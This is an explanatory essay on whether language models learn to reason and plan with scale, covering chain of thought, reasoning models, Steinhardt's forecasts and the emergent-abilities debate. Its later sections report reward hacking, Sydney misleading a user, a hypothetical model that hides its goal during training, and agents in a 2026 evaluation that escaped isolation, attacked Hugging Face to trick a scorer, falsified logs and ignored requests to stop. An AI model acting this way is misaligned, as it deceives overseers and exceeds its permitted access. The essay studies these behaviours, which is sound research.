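# Do large language models learn to reason and plan as they scale?

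## What reasoning, planning and memorisation mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to write software, work through mathematics and organise projects, which all seem to take many connected steps. Researchers disagree about whether learning to predict text has given the models a general ability to reason and plan, or a vast stock of remembered patterns that often produces the same results. They disagree partly about what "reason" and "plan" mean. A model can reach a correct answer in several quite different ways, and researchers can rarely tell from the answer alone which one it used.

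### How a model produces text

Most leading models use a design called the transformer. A program splits the incoming text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one token draw on the tokens before it. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. At the end of the stack, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks a token, and the calculation starts again with that token added to the text. Each run through the stack is called a pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the token after "2 + 2 =" gets about as much computation as the token after a hard physics question.

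Training sets the strengths of the connections inside the network, called weights. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions miss. The training loss measures how badly they miss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1),

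the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 1/100 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions reasoning. It does penalise a model that cannot tell what follows "12 × 34 =", though, and much of the argument over planning turns on how far that kind of pressure goes.

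Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) defines scaling laws as empirically supported hypotheses about how a model's behaviour on a task changes with those quantities. A separate dispute is whether particular abilities appear gradually or suddenly as scale grows.

### Why written steps help

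A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can do in a single pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a transformer can carry out a fixed series of operations, but has trouble when each result determines the next operation and the number of operations can't be known in advance. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports known results that place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps within a class called TC⁰, roughly the set of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input. The limit matters as problems grow, so a single pass may still be enough for a small puzzle.

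A model can get around the limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer. Once the model has written "12 × 4 = 48", the 48 is part of the input and the next pass can start from it. Each written token adds another pass through the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth, given T written steps, can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. With no cap on the number of steps, it can imitate any computer program. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also covers "looped" transformers, which add steps by running the same layers repeatedly without producing text in between.

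These theorems are about what a model could do with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on multiplication problems with the working written out. The model was nearly perfect on the kinds of problem it had trained on but failed on those that needed more steps, whether in sequence or in parallel.

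Chat models before late 2024 could write out their steps, but their developers had mostly tuned them on example answers and human preferences. OpenAI released a preview version of o1 on 12 September 2024. According to the company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole output for its result, whereas pretraining scores each token against a given text. A reasoning model is a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before it answers.

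The Chinese company DeepSeek published more about its method. It trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary pretrained model. The rewards came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether the code ran and whether the format was right (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Nobody wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. As training went on, answers grew longer and scores rose. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" often mark the points where the model goes back over what it has written. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full model the company added thousands of examples of working written in a conversational style, along with further rounds of training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

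The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle to show how models with and without reasoning training differ. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training immediately answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the clues, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on coffee.

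### Recall, procedure and search

A language model can answer 12 × 34 by recall if its training text contained "12 × 34 = 408" often enough. It can also work out the answer using a learned procedure: 12 × 4 is 48, 12 × 30 is 360, and the sum is 408. The same steps work for numbers that appear nowhere in the training text. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so consistently correct answers on random pairs are hard to explain by memorisation.

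Multiplying involves no search, because each step determines the next. Working backwards from a product can involve search. To find two two-digit numbers whose product is 408 and whose sum is 46, one can try 17 and 24, which have the right product, discard them because their sum is 41, and go on to 12 and 34. But anyone who remembers the quadratic formula can find the same pair without trial and error. A single problem may therefore be solvable by recall, by procedure or by search.

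The line between memorisation and reasoning is not sharp in actual models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four pretrained models answer short sums such as 226 − 68. It found individual neurons, the network's small processing units, that each respond to a crude pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Many such neurons together single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a table of stored sums or the method that children learn at school. Partial rules of this sort can also make a model look more competent than it is. Dziri and colleagues (2023) showed that models learn to get the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two factors, a rule that is always valid but does not determine the middle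 digits. In their tests, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right.

A network can learn a proper procedure and run it without writing out the steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, the model scored under 1%. They trained a second model on examples that included the working, then removed a little more of it at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This model scored 100%. Its first layer computed products of single digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, where the second layer could retrieve them. Two layers were therefore enough to carry out the procedure, but the model did not learn it from questions and answers alone.

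Route-finding illustrates search more clearly. Suppose a map has one-way roads from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and E to G, and the task is to get from A to G. A model that has seen the route "A, C, E, G" can recall it. A model that knows the map well can instead use a procedure described in *ALPINE* (2024). It keeps one table of which places adjoin and another of which places can be reached from which, and always moves to an adjoining place from which the goal can be reached. At A, it chooses C over B because G can't be reached from B. It doesn't explore routes when answering, because it has already learned which places can be reached.

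If the map is new and appears only in the question, a model has no stored tables and has to search for a route. It might follow B to D, find a dead end, go back, and follow C to E to G. It can write out this search in a chain of thought, including the wrong turns. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on written-out searches that contained mistakes and backtracking, and its search accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on the best paths. A model can also search within a single pass. The small networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* kept a set of reachable places for every place on the map, and each layer merged sets that overlapped. On the map above, C's set comes to include G, and A's set then absorbs C's. The distance this method can search grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the networks had more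 and more trouble learning it as the maps got larger, and adding parameters did not help.

All of this makes test scores hard to interpret, especially when the training data is contaminated, meaning that it contains test problems or close copies of them. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish contamination from a milder case, in which the training data contains many problems of the same type but not the test items themselves. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to work out the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need to do little more than apply a practised pattern. Keeping the test questions hidden guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't stop a model from training on similar problems.

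### Definitions that a test can use

Nwadike and colleagues use "reasoning" only for search through intermediate steps, where both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. Common usage is broader and also counts applying a sound procedure to an unfamiliar problem. The broader sense is more convenient for testing. It treats general reasoning as the ability to solve new problems that need several dependent steps, including problems that are longer or differently worded than those in training. Researchers can then measure how far performance drops as problems become less familiar.

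Planning means choosing present steps because of the later state they lead to. On the map above, if the destination changes from G to D, the right first move changes from C to B, even though nothing near A has changed. A model that still favours C is acting out of habit. It behaves as a planner would if it chooses its first move to suit the destination, across maps it has never seen.

A model may write its plan out in a chain of thought, or the plan may be latent, meaning that the model carries it in its activations without writing it down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning). In the paper's simplest example, "Someone who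 handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". Being able to decode a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a perfectly predictable future without needing a plan.

### Scores and what lies behind them

Behavioural evidence is what a model outputs, usually summarised as scores. Internal evidence is about what the network represents and uses. Researchers gather it by reading the network's activations with probes and by altering them to see what changes. The two kinds of evidence can support opposite conclusions, as they did for a model trained on Manhattan taxi rides.

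Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn. The best of them made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was tangled, and forced detours made its driving much worse. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they altered the activations to place the taxi next to its goal, the model's next turn generally took it there. They also found a separate "compass" that tracked the direction of the goal. When they disabled it, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant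 destinations.

The errors arose because the representations of thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, far from the goal, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The bad routes were therefore poor evidence that the map was missing. It would be equally wrong to conclude from a good map that a model navigates well. Hanna and Ameisen also warn that probes can detect information that a network contains but never uses.

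### More than one kind of scaling

A newer model may do better because its developers pretrained a larger network on more text, added reinforcement learning, or let the model write more for each answer. People call all of these "scaling", but the original scaling laws describe only the first, and the last doesn't change the model's weights.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, help to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of generating more text. GPT-4o, a chat model, solved between 9% and 12% of the problems in a single attempt (the announcement gives both numbers), and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%, with no change to the model. The same 64-answer vote raised GPT-4o's score only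 to about 13%. Generating more text seems to have helped much more after reinforcement learning than before it, though OpenAI disclosed too little about how the two models differ to be sure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not separate the two effects either, because its answers grew longer during the training that improved it. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

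Opinion on whether language models learn to reason and plan falls roughly into three camps. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that models will learn to plan because planning improves prediction. Dziri and colleagues hold that models mostly retrieve and recombine pieces of computations from their training data. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gathers later findings that support this view, including evidence that some high-scoring models recite solution templates and falter on slightly altered problems. Others think that models learn partial procedures that apply more widely as the models scale. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found fit the claim that the procedures are partial. Hanna and Ameisen found half-formed planning mechanisms in mid-sized models and more developed ones in a larger model, which fits the claim that the procedures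 improve with scale.

All three views predict good scores on familiar problems. On long and unfamiliar ones, the retrieval view predicts that scores will collapse, while the partial-procedure view predicts that models will succeed up to some limit, which will rise as they improve. If Steinhardt is right, models should also choose early steps for the sake of later ones, even when no stored pattern would lead them to.

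## Steinhardt's 2023 argument that text predictors will learn to plan

In his 2023 essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Jacob Steinhardt argued that text prediction leads to planning. ChatGPT was a few months old at the time, and reasoning models did not yet exist. Steinhardt was concerned about safety and focused on two dangerous abilities that future models might acquire: deceiving the people who supervise them, and pursuing goals by choosing among many long-term courses of action. The second seems to need planning, so Steinhardt asks in part of the essay whether a model that only predicts the next token would learn to plan.

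Steinhardt had written about abrupt change in AI before his 2023 essay. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he warned that machine-learning systems can quickly come to look different. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he defined emergence as qualitative change caused by a quantitative increase in scale. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when there is a large, dense mass of it. He thought AI had already gone through several changes like this, so a forecaster who only extends current trends will miss some important developments. An ability that no current model shows has no trend to extend, so in the 2023 essay he proposed two rules for forecasting such abilities.

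### Two rules for forecasting new abilities

The first rule relies on training loss, which falls predictably as models and their training data grow. Steinhardt considers an ability a good candidate to emerge if it would lower the loss and current models lack it. He checked the rule against abilities that had already appeared. Arithmetic lowers the loss because some training text contains sums. Recognising the kind of task from the earlier text also lowers the loss, because it helps to predict what comes next.

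This check is weaker than it looks, because Steinhardt chose abilities that he knew had emerged. A harder test would list abilities that ought to lower the loss and count how many never appeared. Steinhardt gave three ways the rule could fail. The loss might level off above zero before the ability appears. Other abilities might lower the loss enough without it. And the fixed number of layers limits what a network can compute in a single pass, however useful the result would be. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* points out that this limit is part of the reason GPT-3 could not divide large numbers in one go.

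Training also does not always find an ability that would lower the loss. Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer large enough to carry out a multiplication procedure that would have cut its loss sharply, but it did not learn the procedure from questions and answers alone. The first rule is therefore more useful for identifying abilities that models might learn than for predicting when, or whether, they will learn them.

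Steinhardt's second rule is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models get larger and train on more and better data. His main example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This made small models less accurate and helped only very large ones. He suggested that small models make so many mistakes in the intermediate steps that they do better answering directly. In this case people made the switch by changing the prompt. He expected similar switches inside networks during training, as in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

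The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found don't fit this rule well. Those models had accumulated crude heuristics without replacing them. Once the heuristics together give the right answers to short sums, learning a proper procedure would reduce the loss very little. The same could happen with planning. A model might learn thousands of habits about how stories, proofs and programs usually continue, and those habits might predict ordinary text so well that training puts little pressure on it to learn anything more general.

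### Why text might teach planning

Steinhardt's third premise is that the training text reflects people's plans. People write with some plan in mind, if only about how the sentence will end, and those who write to teach or persuade have aims beyond the text. Much writing is also about people with plans, such as characters in novels and the subjects of histories and news reports. A model that can simulate this planning should predict the text better.

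Suppose a woman in a story sells her car, takes Portuguese lessons and asks her sister to look after the cat. A model that combines these clues can predict that she will move to Lisbon. If that raises its probability for the word "Lisbon" from 1/100 to 1/4, the loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 1.4.

But the example only requires the model to recognise a plan, which is easier than making one. A chess fan can often see what a grandmaster is attacking after five moves, without being able to find the attack. To predict the first quiet move, the fan would have to work out the plan, because nothing on the board reveals it yet. Clues to a plan also build up as a passage of text goes on, so a model can predict most of the passage by recognising where it is heading. The pressure to plan is strongest in the early words, which are a small part of the passage.

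The fourth premise is that models had already begun to plan by 2022. Steinhardt cited Jacob Andreas (2022) for evidence that language models represent the beliefs, intentions and goals of the people in a text, and that these representations affect what the models write. He also cited Brooks and colleagues (2022), who showed that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, could simulate policy iteration from material in its prompt. Policy iteration is a standard method for improving decisions by repeatedly estimating how well the current way of acting will turn out and changing it wherever another action looks better. Finally, he cited chain-of-thought answers, which suggested that models could plan solutions to problems.

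Steinhardt rightly called this evidence preliminary. A model may represent a character's goal without finding a way to reach it, and a model that can follow a planning method under a suitable prompt may not use one unprompted. His example from Codex is also ambiguous. When a program has to return a running total, Codex first creates a variable to hold the total and often names it "sum". It may do so because it has represented the end of the program in advance, or because many programs in its training data begin that way. To tell which, researchers would have to look inside the model or give it programs unlike any it had seen.

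### How much planning is worth in training loss

Even if planning lowers the loss, it may not lower it by much. Suppose planning matters for one token in 1,000 and doubles the probability the model gives to each of those tokens. The loss on each one falls by 0.69, so the average loss falls by about 0.0007, or 0.035% for a model whose loss is 2. Learning more names, idioms and facts could easily lower the loss more, and a network of limited size will tend to use its capacity on those first.

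The same objection applies to arithmetic, which also makes up a small part of ordinary text, yet models learned some arithmetic anyway. In a training set of a trillion tokens, one token in 1,000 is still a billion tokens. And as a model learns the easier predictions, difficult ones make up more of the remaining loss. So the objection seems to be mostly about when models will learn to plan. It also suggests that planning will be uneven, appearing first in kinds of text where it often improves predictions, such as code. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the larger model had more developed planning mechanisms is consistent with this account. A more serious objection is that next-token training may discourage looking ahead, because the model always sees the correct earlier words while it learns. Steinhardt expected next-token predictors to plan less than systems trained by reinforcement learning,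 but thought they would still acquire most of the same mechanisms.

### From representing plans to pursuing goals

A model that can represent plans does not necessarily use them to get anything. Steinhardt bridged this gap with the idea of optimization power. A system has high optimization power if it considers a large and diverse range of possible policies, or ways of acting, for achieving some goal. Usually that means both that it chooses actions for their long-term consequences and that it has many kinds of action available. He compared four systems:

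| System | How far ahead it looks | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | Medium to long | Narrow: moves on a Go board |
| A stock-trading program that learns by reinforcement, without pretraining | Short to medium | Medium to wide |
| Codex | Medium, to the end of a program | Medium: it only writes text, but people run the programs |
| A future personal assistant with internet access and other tools | Long | Wide |

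Steinhardt worried about optimization power because it gives a system more ways to reward hack, or earn a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. An assistant tasked with making its user successful and happy might gradually persuade the user to accept lower standards. Steinhardt cited experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which systems exploited flaws in their reward more as model size, training time and the precision of their actions increased. Gao and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when they chose the best answer from a larger set of candidates. Choosing among candidate answers also raised o1's score on the AIME, so the same method can improve real performance on one task and exploit a bad measure on another.

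Steinhardt described three ways a text predictor's plans could come to serve long-term goals. The first is reinforcement learning, which extends the model's horizon from one token to a whole reply. The second is training on text that people have selected by outcome. In two studies from 2022, researchers had a model write several solutions to each problem, kept those that reached the most common answer or the known correct one, and trained the model on them. The model still learned by predicting the next token, but every token came from a solution that had apparently worked. The third is a prompt that leads the model to write as a character with long-term goals, since the model may then plan on the character's behalf. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 by suggesting that the user's phone was faulty and claiming to have reliable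 sources.

Reinforcement learning has since become by far the most important of these in practice. The success of reasoning models supports Steinhardt's view that such training brings out planning, but it does not show how much planning the pretrained model could already do, which is the subject of his first three premises. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) similarly argues that models trained this way may learn to plan towards goals they represent internally, but it is also a position paper, not an experiment.

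Steinhardt expected models to develop "drives", comparable to hunger or curiosity in people, that lead them to carry out coherent long-term plans, but he did not expect them to pursue a fixed goal perfectly. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) he discussed a thought experiment in which a model with its own goal behaves as its trainers want during training, so that training does not change the goal, and then pursues the goal after release. He thought long-term planning was likely to emerge because it is useful for so many tasks. He doubted that the full scenario would occur, because a model that had the intended goal would do just as well in training, and because most agents, including people, do not maximise any particular reward.

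Steinhardt returned to drives in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023), where he traced unwanted drives either to reward hacking or to skills that help during training but have bad effects elsewhere. In one scenario in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), a model's drive to acquire information leads it to hack into computer systems. These essays assume very capable models. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), he predicted that a 2030 model would outcompete most professional mathematicians wherever a computer can check the work.

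### How gradual improvement could produce sudden deception

Steinhardt defined deception as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. The definition does not depend on intent. It covers mild cases he already saw in 2023, such as a chatbot that claims not to know an answer it can give. He expected blatant deception, such as fabricating facts, to emerge differently, because human raters punish it heavily when they notice it.

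He illustrated this with answers that raters score from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody detects gets 6.5, and one that a rater catches gets 1. If deception goes undetected with probability p, its expected score is

6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p.

Deception is better than honesty only when it earns more than 6 on average, which requires p to be greater than 5/5.5, or about 91%. It earns 5.95 at 90% and 6.06 at 92%. A system that always takes the better option would therefore go from never deceiving to always deceiving as its skill rose by those two percentage points.

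Real models would change less abruptly, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. Suppose the chance of success follows a bell curve across questions, with a standard deviation of three points. When the average is 85%, deception is the better strategy on about 2% of questions, and this share rises to about 17%, 51% and 85% at averages of 88%, 91% and 94%. A nine-point gain in skill would therefore turn a rare behaviour into the usual one. Someone who tested the model at the start would see almost no deception and might wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

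The calculation assumes that the model can accurately judge its chances and act on them. But reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that happens to occur and earn a reward, so a model that never tries deception isn't rewarded for it, even if it would have worked well. Small tricks that sometimes succeed could therefore build up gradually. The break-even rate also depends heavily on the rewards. If a deceptive answer that a rater catches still gets 4, the rate drops to 80%. If the task is impossible, so that an honest attempt can't score above 1, any chance of success makes deception worth trying.

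### The forecast and the Hugging Face incident

Steinhardt gave a probability of more than 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models. He set no date and did not define how serious the reward hacking had to be, so the forecast was fairly easy to fulfill. Simple forms of reward hacking were already familiar. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI used about a decade ago, a program learned to circle and hit the same targets for points, and it never finished the race.

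Steinhardt's prediction about reward hacking has come true. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek cited the risk of reward hacking as a reason for scoring R1-Zero's reasoning with fixed rules instead of a neural reward model. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which followed the most serious case so far, described reward hacking as present in all current frontier language models.

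In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) had to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is from the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers.

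Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. That fits Steinhardt's arithmetic, since an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by cheating. OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of them. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software library copied the hidden original and was rewarded for it. This looks more like habits building up through reinforcement than a model suddenly crossing a threshold, although OpenAI's account is not conclusive. METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether such behaviour emerges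 suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

The evidence for deception is more mixed. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some false entries, all apparently small tests. But the agents' written reasoning about altering records concerned only the automatic scorer, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Steinhardt was writing about human supervisors, so this half of his forecast has weaker support, at least for the blatant deception that worried him most.

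All of these findings have limits. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of training comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and they found that the agents were often unreliable.

### Reward hacking with and without planning

Reward hacking alone is poor evidence of planning. The boat-race program only had to repeat whatever had earned points before. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, many agents took steps that brought them no immediate benefit and made sense only as preparation for something later. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to give other agents information about the scorer. Many could already produce the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their method too, so they looked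 for ways to make it appear legitimate. Their steps changed when the apparent requirement changed, as one would expect from planning but not from habit.

The agents did not plan especially well. OpenAI's scorer never checked their method, so they could have submitted the answers they already had, and days of work did not improve their scores. OpenAI also describes agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to stop.

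The incident therefore shows both reward hacking and planning, but it supports Steinhardt's later steps better than his earlier ones. The agents had been through extensive reinforcement learning and wrote out much of their planning in chains of thought and messages, so the incident doesn't show how much planning a model learns from predicting text, or whether it can plan without writing anything down. It also provides little evidence that size was the cause. The internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5%. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of that difference came from training without knowing how many agents of each kind the company ran, and for how long.

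## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

Steinhardt's forecast assumed that larger models can acquire abilities that smaller ones show no sign of. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which Wei, Tay and colleagues published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance on a task until they passed a certain size, after which they scored well above chance. Adapting a definition from one of Steinhardt's essays, they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability just by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

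Most of the results came from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models with a similar design but different sizes. The LaMDA models ranged from 2 million to 137 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Wei and colleagues mainly plotted scores against training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

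### Arithmetic and written steps

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots performance on an arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, in the model with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

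Another curve shows LaMDA models' scores on mathematical word problems with and without a chain of thought. Writing out the steps gave no advantage until about 10²³ FLOPs, the pattern Steinhardt cited.

The thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. GPT-3 managed the arithmetic with about a fifth of the computation that LaMDA needed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because its training data was better. The curves also have very few points. GPT-3 had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 14-fold gap in computation, so fairly steady progress between them can look like a sudden jump.

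The jumps were not concentrated in reasoning either. When Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, those tagged as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent, and a fairly low share of mathematics tasks were. Several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly. Still, one of their cases shows the risk of concluding too early that a type of model can't learn an ability. The largest GPT-3 model could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance on the task with the same general approach and about eight times the computation.

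### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p that it gives to the correct token is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, and if errors are independent, then

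exact-match score = p^L.

The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is L × (1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 is as large an improvement as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, but the first step adds 3 percentage points to the exact-match score and the second adds 30. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. At a per-token accuracy of 0.2, the exact-match score is 0.03%, so a model needs more than 3,000 problems to get one right on average, and a test with 100 problems would usually record zero.

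Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a digit, for example, may get several digits wrong at once. But their experiments suggest that treating errors as independent is a good enough approximation for arithmetic. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to GPT-3 models of several sizes. With exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Errors compound in the same way over long sequences of actions, such as those in the Tower of Hanoi.

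Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the abilities in BIG-Bench that Wei had labelled emergent. Over 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. That percentage partly reflects how popular these two scoring rules are, so changing the rule was a more direct test. When they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, for LaMDA, the jumps disappeared.

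In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly, although they had gained nothing new at that size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single characters, but showed a jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point. The paper argues that the analysis produced some of the reported emergent abilities of language models, but does not claim that these models cannot have any.

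Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still flat. They replied that scores still jumped on measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. This reply is weak, because Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that those measures can also turn a small change in the error rate into a large change in the score. Their better reply was the classification tasks, where a model only chooses between options, so errors cannot multiply over a long answer.

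### Thresholds in training loss

Smooth measures can also mislead. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve steadily as a model spreads its probability more evenly, even if it learns nothing about which answers are right. Something like this may have happened in LaMDA. In three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which improved the loss on both right and wrong options. These losses diverged only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially.

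Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used the 0.75 mark to look for jumps that would remain under a better measure. They pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same training loss scored about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually improved. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

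The turning point on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss crossed the threshold. They concluded that emergence should be defined by loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The older definition in terms of size then follows as a special case. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

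L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

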